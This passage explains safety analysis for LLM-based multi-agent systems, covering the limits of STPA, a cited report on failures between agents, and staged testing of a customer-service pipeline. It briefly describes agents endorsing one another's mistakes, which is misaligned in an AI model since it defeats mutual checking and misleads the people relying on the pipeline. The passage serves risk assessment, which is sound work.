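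STPA doesn't give a probability, and it can't guarantee that the analysts have thought of everything, so the whole system still needs testing. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, Gradient Institute, 2025) describes several failures that can arise between agents. For example, agents may agree with one another's mistakes instead of checking them, or each may pursue a reasonable goal but together produce a bad result.

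Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that increase the possible harm. The company with the customer pipeline might begin with simulated customers, then let the pipeline draft replies that staff approve, and finally let it handle a small share of real requests on its own. At each stage, the company should test the complete pipeline, including its real tools, permissions and feedback loops, because changing any of these can introduce an interaction that earlier tests didn't cover.
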